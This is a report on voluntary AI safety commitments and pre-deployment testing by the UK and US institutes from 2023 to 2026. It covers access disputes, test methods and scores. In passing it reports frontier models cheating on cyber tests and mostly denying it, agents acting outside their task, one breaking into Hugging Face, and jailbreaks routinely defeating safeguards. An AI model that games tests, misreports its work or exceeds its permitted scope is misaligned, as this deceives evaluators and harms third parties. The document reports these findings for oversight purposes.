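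Everything in the accord remains voluntary, including the new dates. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The president spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort. A government task force chaired by the director of national intelligence now meets with the companies, which makes them at least informally accountable.

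The accord also comes closer than the 2023 commitments to being a pledge used as an argument against a law. On the day of the signing, the president promised not to restrict AI development and told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Duball describes the accord as a stopgap in the absence of federal legislation. But the president had opposed such legislation before anyone drafted the accord, so it probably did not change his mind. The accord itself says that it may eventually make sense to write the four steps into law.

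Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told NPR that the accord is an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. NPR also noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to take them. For those steps, the accord mainly adds a second opinion from the auditor, and none of the announced deadlines requires a company to publish that opinion.

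## The Bletchley Park testing pledge and the UK institute

On 2 November 2023, a little over three months after the first White House commitments, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak closed a two-day summit at Bletchley Park by announcing that governments and AI companies would test new models together before release. The statement from the session did not require anyone to do so. By April 2024, journalists were reporting that most of the companies had not given the UK institute early access to their models. The institute grew anyway, and by October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, but it still needed a company's permission to test a model before release.

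### Three accounts of one agreement

On the summit's first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about the risks of frontier AI. On the second day, the companies, ten countries and the European Union held a smaller meeting about testing. China did not take part. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, later explained that the meeting concerned security cooperation between like-minded countries, and that Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China anyway.

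The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is the chair's statement from that meeting. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. They acknowledged that these tests should take place before and after deployment, and that governments had an increasing role in making sure outsiders carried them out. But the statement contains no promise by a company to hand over a model, no minimum testing period and no consequence for refusing. Only the UK accepted anything like a deadline, undertaking to have the institute's tests ready for the models due in 2024.

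The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which covers both days, is worded more firmly and reports that countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the next models before release. Sunak (2023) used the firmest wording in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, saying that until then only the companies had tested their models and that this had to change.

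| Text | Wording on testing | What companies undertook |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's statement | Participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating | Nothing specific |
| Chair's summary | Participants "agreed to state-led testing" before release | To support "appropriate independent evaluation" of their next models |
| Sunak's speech | A "landmark agreement" to test models together before release | To "deepen the privileged access" that the UK already had |

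Sunak's version was not exactly false, because a company can "work together" with a government on testing without giving it much. But most people who heard the speech would have concluded that the institute would see new models before the public did. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the agreement was binding. Australia was one of the governments involved, and its deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, welcomed voluntary commitments in the UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), but added that they "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

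Six days later Clifford answered questions from MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He told them that nine companies had agreed to work with governments to test their next models for the most extreme risks before release: the seven original signatories of the White House commitments, the French company Mistral, and Elon Musk's xAI. He said the companies' own tests were not enough because companies lack the secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that some tests require, and because each month of testing delays sales. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, but at that time it had no serious competitor.

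Clifford, who had helped to arrange the agreement, acknowledged that it was not a law. "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow," he said, though he believed the companies had entered into it in good faith. When an MP asked whether they had agreed to give full access, he told her the statement showed that they had agreed to access consistent with testing for extreme risks. The statement contains no such sentence, so he was describing a stronger text than the one the participants had approved. The closest wording is in the chair's summary, where the UK welcomed companies' commitments to work with the institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing".

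### The dispute over access in 2024

The first public sign of trouble was a *Financial Times* report in February 2024, summarised in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024). People close to the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. They pointed out that no law obliged a company to change or delay a product because of the results. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that companies had agreed that governments should test models before release, and that the institute was putting this into practice. A government spokesperson added that testing was under way and that companies would be expected to act on any risks before a launch.

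The companies' questions were reasonable, since the November statement answered neither of them. An open-ended test is also hard to fit into a launch plan. If a company has set a release date and the testers need two more weeks, the company must either delay the release or go ahead before testing is finished, and the participants at Bletchley had not agreed which it should do.

On 17 April Greg Clark, the chair of the MPs' committee, asked the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, whether the institute had been given the access "agreed at Bletchley Park" and whether developers had made the changes it requested. According to *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024), Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record, she replied that she would not identify the models because the information was "highly commercially sensitive", but that she expected developers to act where the institute found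 risks.

Two days later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute access to a model before release. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, summarised the story and the companies' explanations in its newsletter. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 model without giving the institute time to test it, and its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta argued that, as an American company, it should only have to follow American rules. People at other companies worried that secrets might leak or that testing might slow their releases.

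The November statement gives Meta's argument some support, though the argument sounds like an excuse. In the statement, governments accepted a role in seeing that outsiders tested models "developed within their countries", which for a Californian company means the United States. Two sentences later, it preserves the right of other governments to protect their own citizens from models deployed in their countries, which gives the British view some support too. The statement does not settle which government should test first, or whether a company has to satisfy both.

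Companies often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, which helps explain Jack Clark's complaint. Testers can start early on a version that may differ from the final one, or wait for the final version and possibly have only a few days with it. A company and a government can solve this by agreeing on several rounds of access, but that takes more planning than a summit statement does.

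In May the AI Security Institute responded indirectly in its progress report. It had tested one frontier model before deployment, as the chancellor had already announced in that year's Budget, and it wrote of "real engagement" from the leading companies. Its account and Politico's could both be true if one company had given access to one model.

Later that month the MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up the question in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). They treated the press reports as unconfirmed but said that, if they were true, the lack of access would undermine the institute's mission. The committee asked the government to list the models that the institute had tested before release, summarise the findings, and state which changes developers had made or refused to make. It also wanted the government to name any company that had refused access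 and publish that company's reasons. Rowe (2024), in *MPs on AI*, quotes Greg Clark making the same demand of whichever party won the July election.

Labour won the election, and its reply appeared on 10 January 2025 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *1st Special Report*, 2025). According to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a law firm's summary of the reply, the institute was working with several developers, but the government could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive. The government did not name any developers.

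### What the unpublished terms leave open

The institute's agreements with individual companies are not public, unlike the Bletchley statement. In November 2023, Clifford described three agreements with the companies that had promised access that summer. They were long, still under negotiation, and dealt with trade secrets and security. Without seeing them, outsiders cannot tell whether a company had promised access to every major model or only to some, how much notice it had to give, or whether it could stop the institute from publishing a result.

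It is therefore impossible to say whether anyone broke a promise. Suppose a company let the institute try a model through a chat window for three days before the launch. Officials could honestly call that engagement, and a journalist could honestly write that the institute had no proper chance to test the model. In the discussion under the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, one reader suspected that no commitment existed beyond the vague session statement. Another thought that the companies had probably made a verbal agreement and broken its spirit, but had not broken a specific written promise. There is little other evidence. In their quoted replies to Politico, the companies did not dispute that an agreement existed, but this is weak evidence, since a company that wants good relations with a government has little to gain from contradicting its prime minister.

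Commercial secrecy is a good reason not to name a model before the company announces it, but a much weaker one afterwards. Once a model is on sale, a government's testing of it is hardly a trade secret, and some companies advertise it. Security can justify withholding the details of a dangerous finding for longer, but it hardly justifies withholding the model's name. The committee could have received a list of released models and dates of access, without findings, with little harm to anyone who had cooperated.

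### From taskforce to institute

The institute's staff had started work before the summit, although its supporters present it as the summit's main achievement. Infosecurity Magazine dates the launch of the institute's predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce, to April 2023. The government later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. The taskforce had a £100 million budget, a chair, and promises of access from three companies well before November. According to the committee's report, Sunak announced in the week before the summit that the taskforce would become a permanent body.

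The taskforce existed before the summit, but that order is less decisive than it looks, because the taskforce's turn towards safety came at about the same time as the plan for the summit. In June 2023 the New Statesman observed that the original press release about the taskforce had emphasised building British AI models more than safety. By then Sunak was describing its work as "cutting-edge safety research", and he had just agreed with President Biden that the UK would host a summit that autumn. Hogarth also arrived to lead the taskforce at about that time. For most of its first half-year, the taskforce was also preparing for the summit.

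Emran Mian, the senior official responsible, told MPs that the summit had been "an important test for us" and a milestone. The researchers wanted early findings ready for the roundtables, each of which opened with one of their presentations. In one demonstration, a model gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class. Few civil service projects have a fixed date for presenting to foreign ministers and chief executives, which is a strong incentive to get something working.

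The institute also gained partners through the summit. When it launched, the UK government had already agreed to collaborate on testing with the new American institute and with Singapore. The number of companies that had at least discussed early access rose from three to nine. The institute's money and permanent status are harder to attribute to the summit, because the government was already spending £100 million on the work and might have made it permanent anyway.

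Alarm about ChatGPT remains a likely common cause of both the summit and the institute. In the foreword to the institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the minister began with ChatGPT rather than the summit, calling its release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The summit therefore most plausibly did no more than speed the development of an existing body and make it harder to abandon.

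### Money, people and computers

Mian told the committee that the £100 million covered the current financial year and the next, and that the government would continue funding at that level until the end of the decade. That is about £50 million a year. Clifford mentioned a rumour that GPT-4 had cost about $60 million to train, so the institute's annual budget would roughly have paid for training one leading model of 2022. He expected the next generation to cost 10 to 100 times as much. The budget could not have covered training such models, but testing a model costs far less.

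Hiring was the larger problem, and the institute did well at it. By May 2024 it had recruited Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal as research directors, in addition to its 30 or so researchers, and was opening an office in San Francisco to be near the companies. The head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on its advisory board, which gave it a link to the kind of secret knowledge Clifford thought companies lacked. It also had a link to the public contests through Rumman Chowdhury, an organiser of the DEF CON contest, though techUK's *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024) lists her as a notable loss from the British team.

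The government was investing £1.5 billion in computing facilities for public bodies and universities, but the institute's share is not clear from the progress report. The institute needs its own machines mainly to test models that anyone can download and to research better tests, since closed models stay on the developer's machines during testing.

The institute's testing narrowed as it grew. In February 2024 it was developing tests for misuse, effects on society and the strength of safeguards. The results it published that May covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the ability to act without supervision. When the government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, it made clear that the institute would concentrate on crime and national security, not bias. The demonstration about social class at Bletchley belonged to a line of work that the institute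 later gave up. Humane Intelligence and Singapore had run their public challenge on bias only a few months before the change, so a public event covered bias when the permanent body was about to drop it.

### How a pre-deployment test runs

The institute cannot test every model, so it starts by choosing those it estimates are most likely to have harmful capabilities. According to the committee's report, the institute considers how much computing power went into training a model and how many people will be able to use it. The company must then agree to provide access, usually on terms the two sides have already negotiated.

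Clifford told MPs that the government should at least be able to use a model in every way the public would. If the company plans to offer only a chatbot, testers can work through a chat window. If customers will be able to retrain the model on their own data, testers should be able to as well, because retraining can weaken its safeguards. If anyone will be able to download the model, testers need the full model. In 2023 the institute was not asking for the weights of closed models. Clifford's standard is a sensible minimum, but tests of the public version will not show what a thief could do with stolen weights.

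The agreements also provided for access without logging, meaning that the company does not use the institute's prompts to develop later models. This protects any sensitive knowledge in the questions and keeps the test usable on later models.

The testers then give the model tasks. In a cyber test, they might ask it to find a hidden file on an isolated computer network by exploiting a weakness. Inspect, the institute's testing software, can run and record the task. The testers repeat the task because a model's behaviour varies between attempts. If the model succeeds in 10% of attempts, a single attempt will probably fail and make it look harmless. But if the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

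Safeguards need a different kind of test, in which testers make harmful requests in plain language and then repeat them with a jailbreak. For example, a model might refuse 98 of 100 plain requests but only 30 of the same 100 with a jailbreak. Testing only the plain requests would show how the model responds to a careless user but not to a determined one. Tests in chemistry and biology require specialists, because other people may not be able to tell a dangerous answer from a confident but useless one.

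Finally, the institute compares the scores with those of earlier models and tells the company its findings. It does not certify a model as safe, and it takes no responsibility for the decision to release it. The company can repair a weakness, accept the risk or postpone the launch. If it repairs the weakness, the testers should run the same attack again. A short testing period does the most damage at this stage. If testing begins a week before the launch, the company may receive the findings on the fifth day and change the model on the sixth, leaving one day to check whether the change worked.

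For a long time, outsiders could not trace any fix to one of these tests. Then, in September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that the British testers had found in their safeguards and the changes each company had made in response. Unlike the participants at DEF CON, the institute's testers could test again to see whether a fix worked. But the two companies chose what to disclose, so their accounts do not show how often they left a problem unfixed.

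### What the tests have found

The institute published its first results in May 2024, from tests of five models already on the market. Some of the models could supply knowledge with both useful and harmful applications, but they struggled in other areas. The clearest finding was that even basic jailbreaks got past their safeguards. By October 2025 the institute had tested over 30 models, a little more than one a month since it was founded, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The minister did not separate tests before release from tests afterwards, or thorough tests from brief ones, so the total is a poor measure of how well the Bletchley agreement worked. He also reported a clear upward trend in the models' abilities over the previous 18 months, which nobody could have found by testing a single generation.

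Repeated testing also allows the institute to measure how far open models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on its website that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If an early test shows that a new closed model can carry out a certain attack, the government has perhaps half a year's warning before anyone can download a model with the same ability and remove its safeguards. A one-off contest cannot give this warning, because measuring the gap requires comparable tests of many models over several years.

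In April 2026 the institute published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations. The model completed a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish. The institute thus had access to one of the most sensitive models of the time, two years after Anthropic had released Claude 3 without waiting for the institute.

That July the institute reported on whether models cheat in its cyber tests. All five models it examined did, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). A model that finds the answer file, for example, can pass a hacking test without being able to hack anything. Testers who look only at the final score will then overestimate its skill and may underestimate its willingness to break rules. They have to read the records of what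 the model did, which takes much longer than counting successes.

The latest results show how quickly a test can become too easy. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported on 2 December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Once models can beat that range, it no longer shows which of them is stronger or how much better the next will be. To keep comparing models over time, the institute then has to build a harder range and run older models on it too. A permanent body can do this, but it needs continued funding just to measure as well as it did the year before.

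Testing has risks of its own. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted outside their task, and it paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened security. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute could resume most of its work by 1 October.

### Access in 2026

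Ministers remained as secretive as in 2024. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let the institute test their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3 after a complaint about Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it is testing or has access to (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A Conservative minister and a Labour one had now given much the same answer. Since some companies announce their cooperation and the government never identifies those that refuse, the public hears mostly about the companies that cooperate.

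News of refusals therefore comes from the press. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would give the institute its new models to test. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. The institute's most dangerous cyber tests were on hold at the time, which may have made a company more reluctant to hand over a powerful model, but the timing alone does not prove a connection.

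A refusal of early access in 2026 was a greater loss to the institute than one in 2024, because it now had a working set of tests and years of results for comparison. It could still test the models after release and avoid a gap in the series, but by then the public, including any criminals, would have them too. The institute can test any model once it is on sale, so the December results on GPT-6.2 Astra do not show that OpenAI had restored early access.

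A legal right of access would remove this uncertainty, and governments have repeatedly promised something like it. In November 2023, when MPs asked why there was no AI bill, Mian answered that existing regulators had the powers they needed. For frontier models, he pointed to the government's growing ability to test them before deployment. He came close to citing the Bletchley pledge as a reason not to legislate, because that ability was of little use before deployment unless companies kept the pledge. However, according to the chair's summary, several participants at the summit argued that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis.

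In its January 2025 reply, the new government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing and to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. That July, a minister asked about mandatory testing before release again promised AI legislation, as Parallel Parliament records. As of October, the official description was still "voluntary collaboration". In April 2026, when an MP asked about requiring independent assessments of dangerous systems, the minister described the institute's role as building evidence to inform government decisions.

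Dame Chi Onwurah, who now chaired the MPs' committee, raised the subject again in a letter to Narayan on 4 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. In the letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering new statutory requirements. She also objected to Matt Clifford's plan to remain chair of a public research funding agency while taking a senior lobbying job at Anthropic. The reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were withholding their new models came three weeks later. The companies were free to do so, as Clifford had told the same committee in 2023.

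## The US government's testing centre from 2023 to 2026

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, the US government announced that it would set up its own AI safety institute. By May 2026 the centre had testing agreements with five companies and had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models. A month later, administration officials reportedly told it to stop publishing the results. By autumn it had a new name and no permanent director, and some of its senior staff were about to start reporting to the White House.

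### Announced in Britain, housed at NIST

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo unveiled the institute while in Britain for the summit. The summit did not create the institute, however. President Biden had signed his executive order on AI two days earlier, and the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* states that he had the institute set up under NIST to support the department's duties under that order. The summit gave officials a date and an audience for the announcement, and it may also have helped to bring about the partnership with the UK institute. That partnership was part of the American plan from the first day and led to joint tests a year later.

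NIST, the standards agency behind the CAMLIS exercise, was a natural home for measurement work but a less obvious one for a body that might need to say no to a company, because NIST is not a regulator. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) first listed tasks that suited a standards agency. The institute would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-made content, and would provide places where outside researchers could study the risks. Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as its first director.

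The centre has always had little money for this work. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding that year at about $15 million, because it also counts a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. According to Transformer, the UK institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The two comparisons are roughly consistent, since both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

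The centre's staff were few but well qualified. Transformer reports that many people consider them some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and the head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. But their small number limited how much they could do at once, and they had to test American and foreign models, write guidelines for industry and coordinate several government departments.

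### The agreements of August 2024

The centre had no legal right to see a model, so it needed the companies' consent. On 29 August 2024 it announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these set out how the centre would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. The centre would also do research with the companies and, together with the UK institute, advise them on safety improvements.

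Access after release is valuable even when testers have already seen the model, because they have more time, can test the version that customers use, and can try tricks that the public has discovered in the meantime. NIST mentioned no minimum period for testing before release, and no power to delay or block a release if the results were bad.

NIST said that the evaluations would build on the executive order and on the voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House. This is some of the better evidence that a public pledge helped sustained testing, because officials made the connection themselves. In 2023 the companies had promised external red-teaming without naming a tester, and now two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, had a government tester with continuing access. The evidence is still not strong, because governments often present new initiatives as results of earlier ones.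 The two companies, which later scored highest in Wang and colleagues' assessment of the 2023 commitments, may also have been willing to allow testing without the pledge.

### Two joint tests before release

The American and British testers first worked together on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on 22 October 2024. They then tested OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Each company received the findings before releasing its model.

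The testers examined Claude in four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. They examined o1 in only the first three. Each country ran its own tests and discussed methods and results with the other. Some tests were lists of questions. In others, the model worked as an agent. Software gave it a task and tools, ran each command it proposed and showed it the result, until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. Experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) and three other parts of the federal government helped the Americans test o1.

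According to the technical report on Claude by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the testers first ran practice tasks and read the results to find problems that had held the model back, such as a confusing instruction. They fixed these problems before running the full set of tasks. Otherwise, a model might fail because of the testers' own software, and they would underestimate its capabilities.

The testers gave the same tasks to models that were already public, for comparison. Releasing a new model adds little danger if it can do no more than a model anyone can already use. The table gives the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

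| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model, November | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving other AI models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

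An apprentice here has one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. In the third row, 100% is the greatest improvement people had achieved on the same tasks. The other rows show the share of tasks solved.

Neither model appeared to be a large advance. The clearest improvement was on the American hacking challenges, where o1 solved 18 of 40 (45%), against 14 for the best comparison model. Three of the 18 were cryptography challenges that no other model had solved. But the testers counted a challenge as solved if at least one of ten attempts worked, and o1 solved one of those three in only one of its ten attempts. On average, a single attempt succeeded 34.5% of the time for o1 and 29.8% for the best comparison model, so the gap was about half as wide for an attacker with only one attempt.

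In biology, the Americans used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Claude did much worse than human experts on most of them, but it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when the testers gave it software for analysing those sequences. Tools also helped o1. The British did not publish their biology findings for either model.

In the most worrying result, the American testers got past Claude's safeguards in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks. The British testers added some of their own and could also routinely get past the safeguards. NIST noted that this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems, and that a company may have protections beyond those tested. Anthropic was entitled to release the model and did so. NIST's summaries do not mention any changes by either company in response to the findings.

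### How firm the scores were

Both reports warn readers not to treat them as a verdict on whether a model is safe or fit for release. The testers said they had access for a limited period but did not disclose its length. They expected users to find better ways of using the models and, in Claude's case, of getting round the safeguards. They thought a longer test with more money and more kinds of agent would support firmer conclusions.

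The version of o1 that they received also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, and it lacked some of the safety measures planned for the public version. The testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) state that, in the time available, the British team could not say how capable the model might be at its best. Officials most want that estimate from a pre-deployment test, because a criminal with a year to experiment will get closer to the model's full capability than a government team with a short deadline.

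The small number of tasks was another problem. The British suite had only 13 hacking tasks at apprentice level, so one more success would raise a score by almost eight percentage points. The report on o1 gives two figures for the model's score on these tasks, 46% in its summary and 36% in its detailed results. NIST's page also gives 36%, which is probably the right figure.

A larger uncertainty is that Claude's scores differed between the two reports. In November, it solved 36% of the apprentice-level hacking tasks. In December, when it served as a comparison model for o1, it solved 46% on a British suite with the same number and mix of tasks. On the American test of AI development, it scored 57% in November, but no comparison model scored above 49% in December. Anthropic had not changed the model's abilities this much within a month, but the November test used a pre-release version, and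 the testers kept changing the software through which the models worked.

Anyone who compared o1's 48% in December with Claude's 57% in November would have thought o1 was clearly weaker at improving other AI models. The US centre avoided this mistake by retesting the older models under the same conditions as o1, which scored within one point of the best comparison model.

The public saw none of these findings when the models launched. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety document released with the model, mentions that the two institutes had tested a version of o1 but leaves out their results. NIST published its o1 findings 13 days after that model's release and its Claude findings four weeks after Claude's.

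### A new name and a new remit

The centre changed considerably when President Trump took office, and people expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Some staff have left since. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had been used to justify censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". But the institute's standards were voluntary, and it had no power to limit anyone.

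The new remit kept much of the old work. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also write security guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards. The remit no longer included authenticating AI-made content, one of the tasks announced in 2023. CAISI's new tasks were to assess foreign AI systems, look for back doors in adversaries' systems, and represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

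Observers interpreted the change in opposite ways. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition between countries. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed what he called the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. On testing, MacKenzie was more accurate at first, because CAISI kept evaluating models for much the same dangers. But Carvao was right to point to accountability, which is where trouble arose. CAISI's new duty to defend American companies against foreign regulation also fits awkwardly with its old duty to examine their products.

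CAISI's findings were still reaching the public that autumn. In September 2025, security flaws it had found while working with OpenAI and Anthropic became public, and the two companies described what the British testers had found. CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September, and another of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI could test them without the company's permission and had no commercial relationship to protect when it reported their weaknesses.

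### More companies and more than 40 evaluations

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agency said in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI plan. MeriTalk identifies these as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI now had agreements with all the leading American developers except Meta.

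CAISI had better access than most outsiders get. Developers frequently gave it models with weakened safeguards or none at all. People from other parts of government could take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. Eleven months earlier, Lutnick's remit had referred only to leading unclassified evaluations.

NIST also announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month since the first agreements in August 2024. The total covers tests before and after release and possibly other research, but NIST did not list the models or say how long each evaluation took. Completing 40 thorough tests with such a small staff would be remarkable, but many of the evaluations may have been quick checks.

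The centre's management was less steady than its testing. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026, and the White House removed him after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In May the Department of Commerce also took down the part of its website about the three new agreements, without giving a reason.

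### The halt to public reports

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. Companies could give the government access up to 30 days before a wider launch. The order assigned some of the work to other officials instead of CAISI. It directed the treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and of the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and it let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

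A week later Amrith Ramkumar reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises his story, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. CAISI would go on testing models for the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the job CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The pause applied to CAISI's public reports on models in general, whereas the silence over the CAMLIS exercise had concerned a single report.

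The reason, according to the *Journal*'s unnamed sources, was growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A report showing that one model is much better than its rivals at breaking into a certain kind of system helps defenders, but criminals can also use it to choose a model. Companies may also hand over unreleased models more readily if they know the results will stay private.

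But the argument supports withholding some details, not whole reports. In the joint reports of 2024, for example, the British left out their biology findings and published the rest. The UK institute also published results on Mythos in April 2026. Its American counterpart then lost the right to publish, partly because of worries about that model.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about the matter on 26 June. Budd (2026) agreed that the NSA's expertise was essential for protecting infrastructure, but he wanted the government to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers to design better tests. He added that the DeepSeek reports had helped businesses to avoid unsafe Chinese models. His letter is a sign that the objection was not partisan. In August members of Congress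 were still asking why the reports had stopped.

### A model shut down, with the testers on the sidelines

That same June the government had Anthropic shut off its newest public model, Fable 5, a step no testing agreement had provided for. Ramkumar said in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that officials feared users could get past the safeguards against cyberattacks and the making of biological weapons. He knew of no earlier case in which the government had told a leading AI company that its model was not safe for the public.

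In 2024, testers had found much the same weakness in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the model still went on sale. The 2026 case differed because models had become far better at hacking and the Commerce Department used export controls, a power held by a different part of the department from CAISI. CAISI itself still had no power to block a release.

CAISI had a marginal role in the decision. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown, and that Fall had received a briefing on the model's technical abilities. But the outcome depended on a struggle between the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the evaluations seem to have had little influence on it. Much the same people delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The US government could now stop a release and had a body that understood the models, but nothing obliged it to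 consider that body's findings.

Transformer also compared what the two countries' testers had contributed to the companies' safety documents. The documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that the British testers had found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer because it had a smaller staff, or it may have found many that the companies could not mention. The secrecy makes it impossible to tell, which is awkward for CAISI because it was asking Congress for more money.

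### An unpublished framework and a line to the White House

The government spent the summer working out how the voluntary reviews would operate. In *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, Tucker (2026) reported that a process was taking shape by 7 August, but that many of its details were confidential. The White House finalised its testing framework that month but had still not released the text by 10 September (CBS News, 2026).

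Secrecy is easier to defend for test results than for the rules of testing, because a framework can state which models it covers, how long the testers have and what happens after a bad result without teaching anyone how to carry out an attack. The Bletchley statement did not address these points. If the American framework settles them, only the companies and the government know the answers, so nobody else can hold either side to them.

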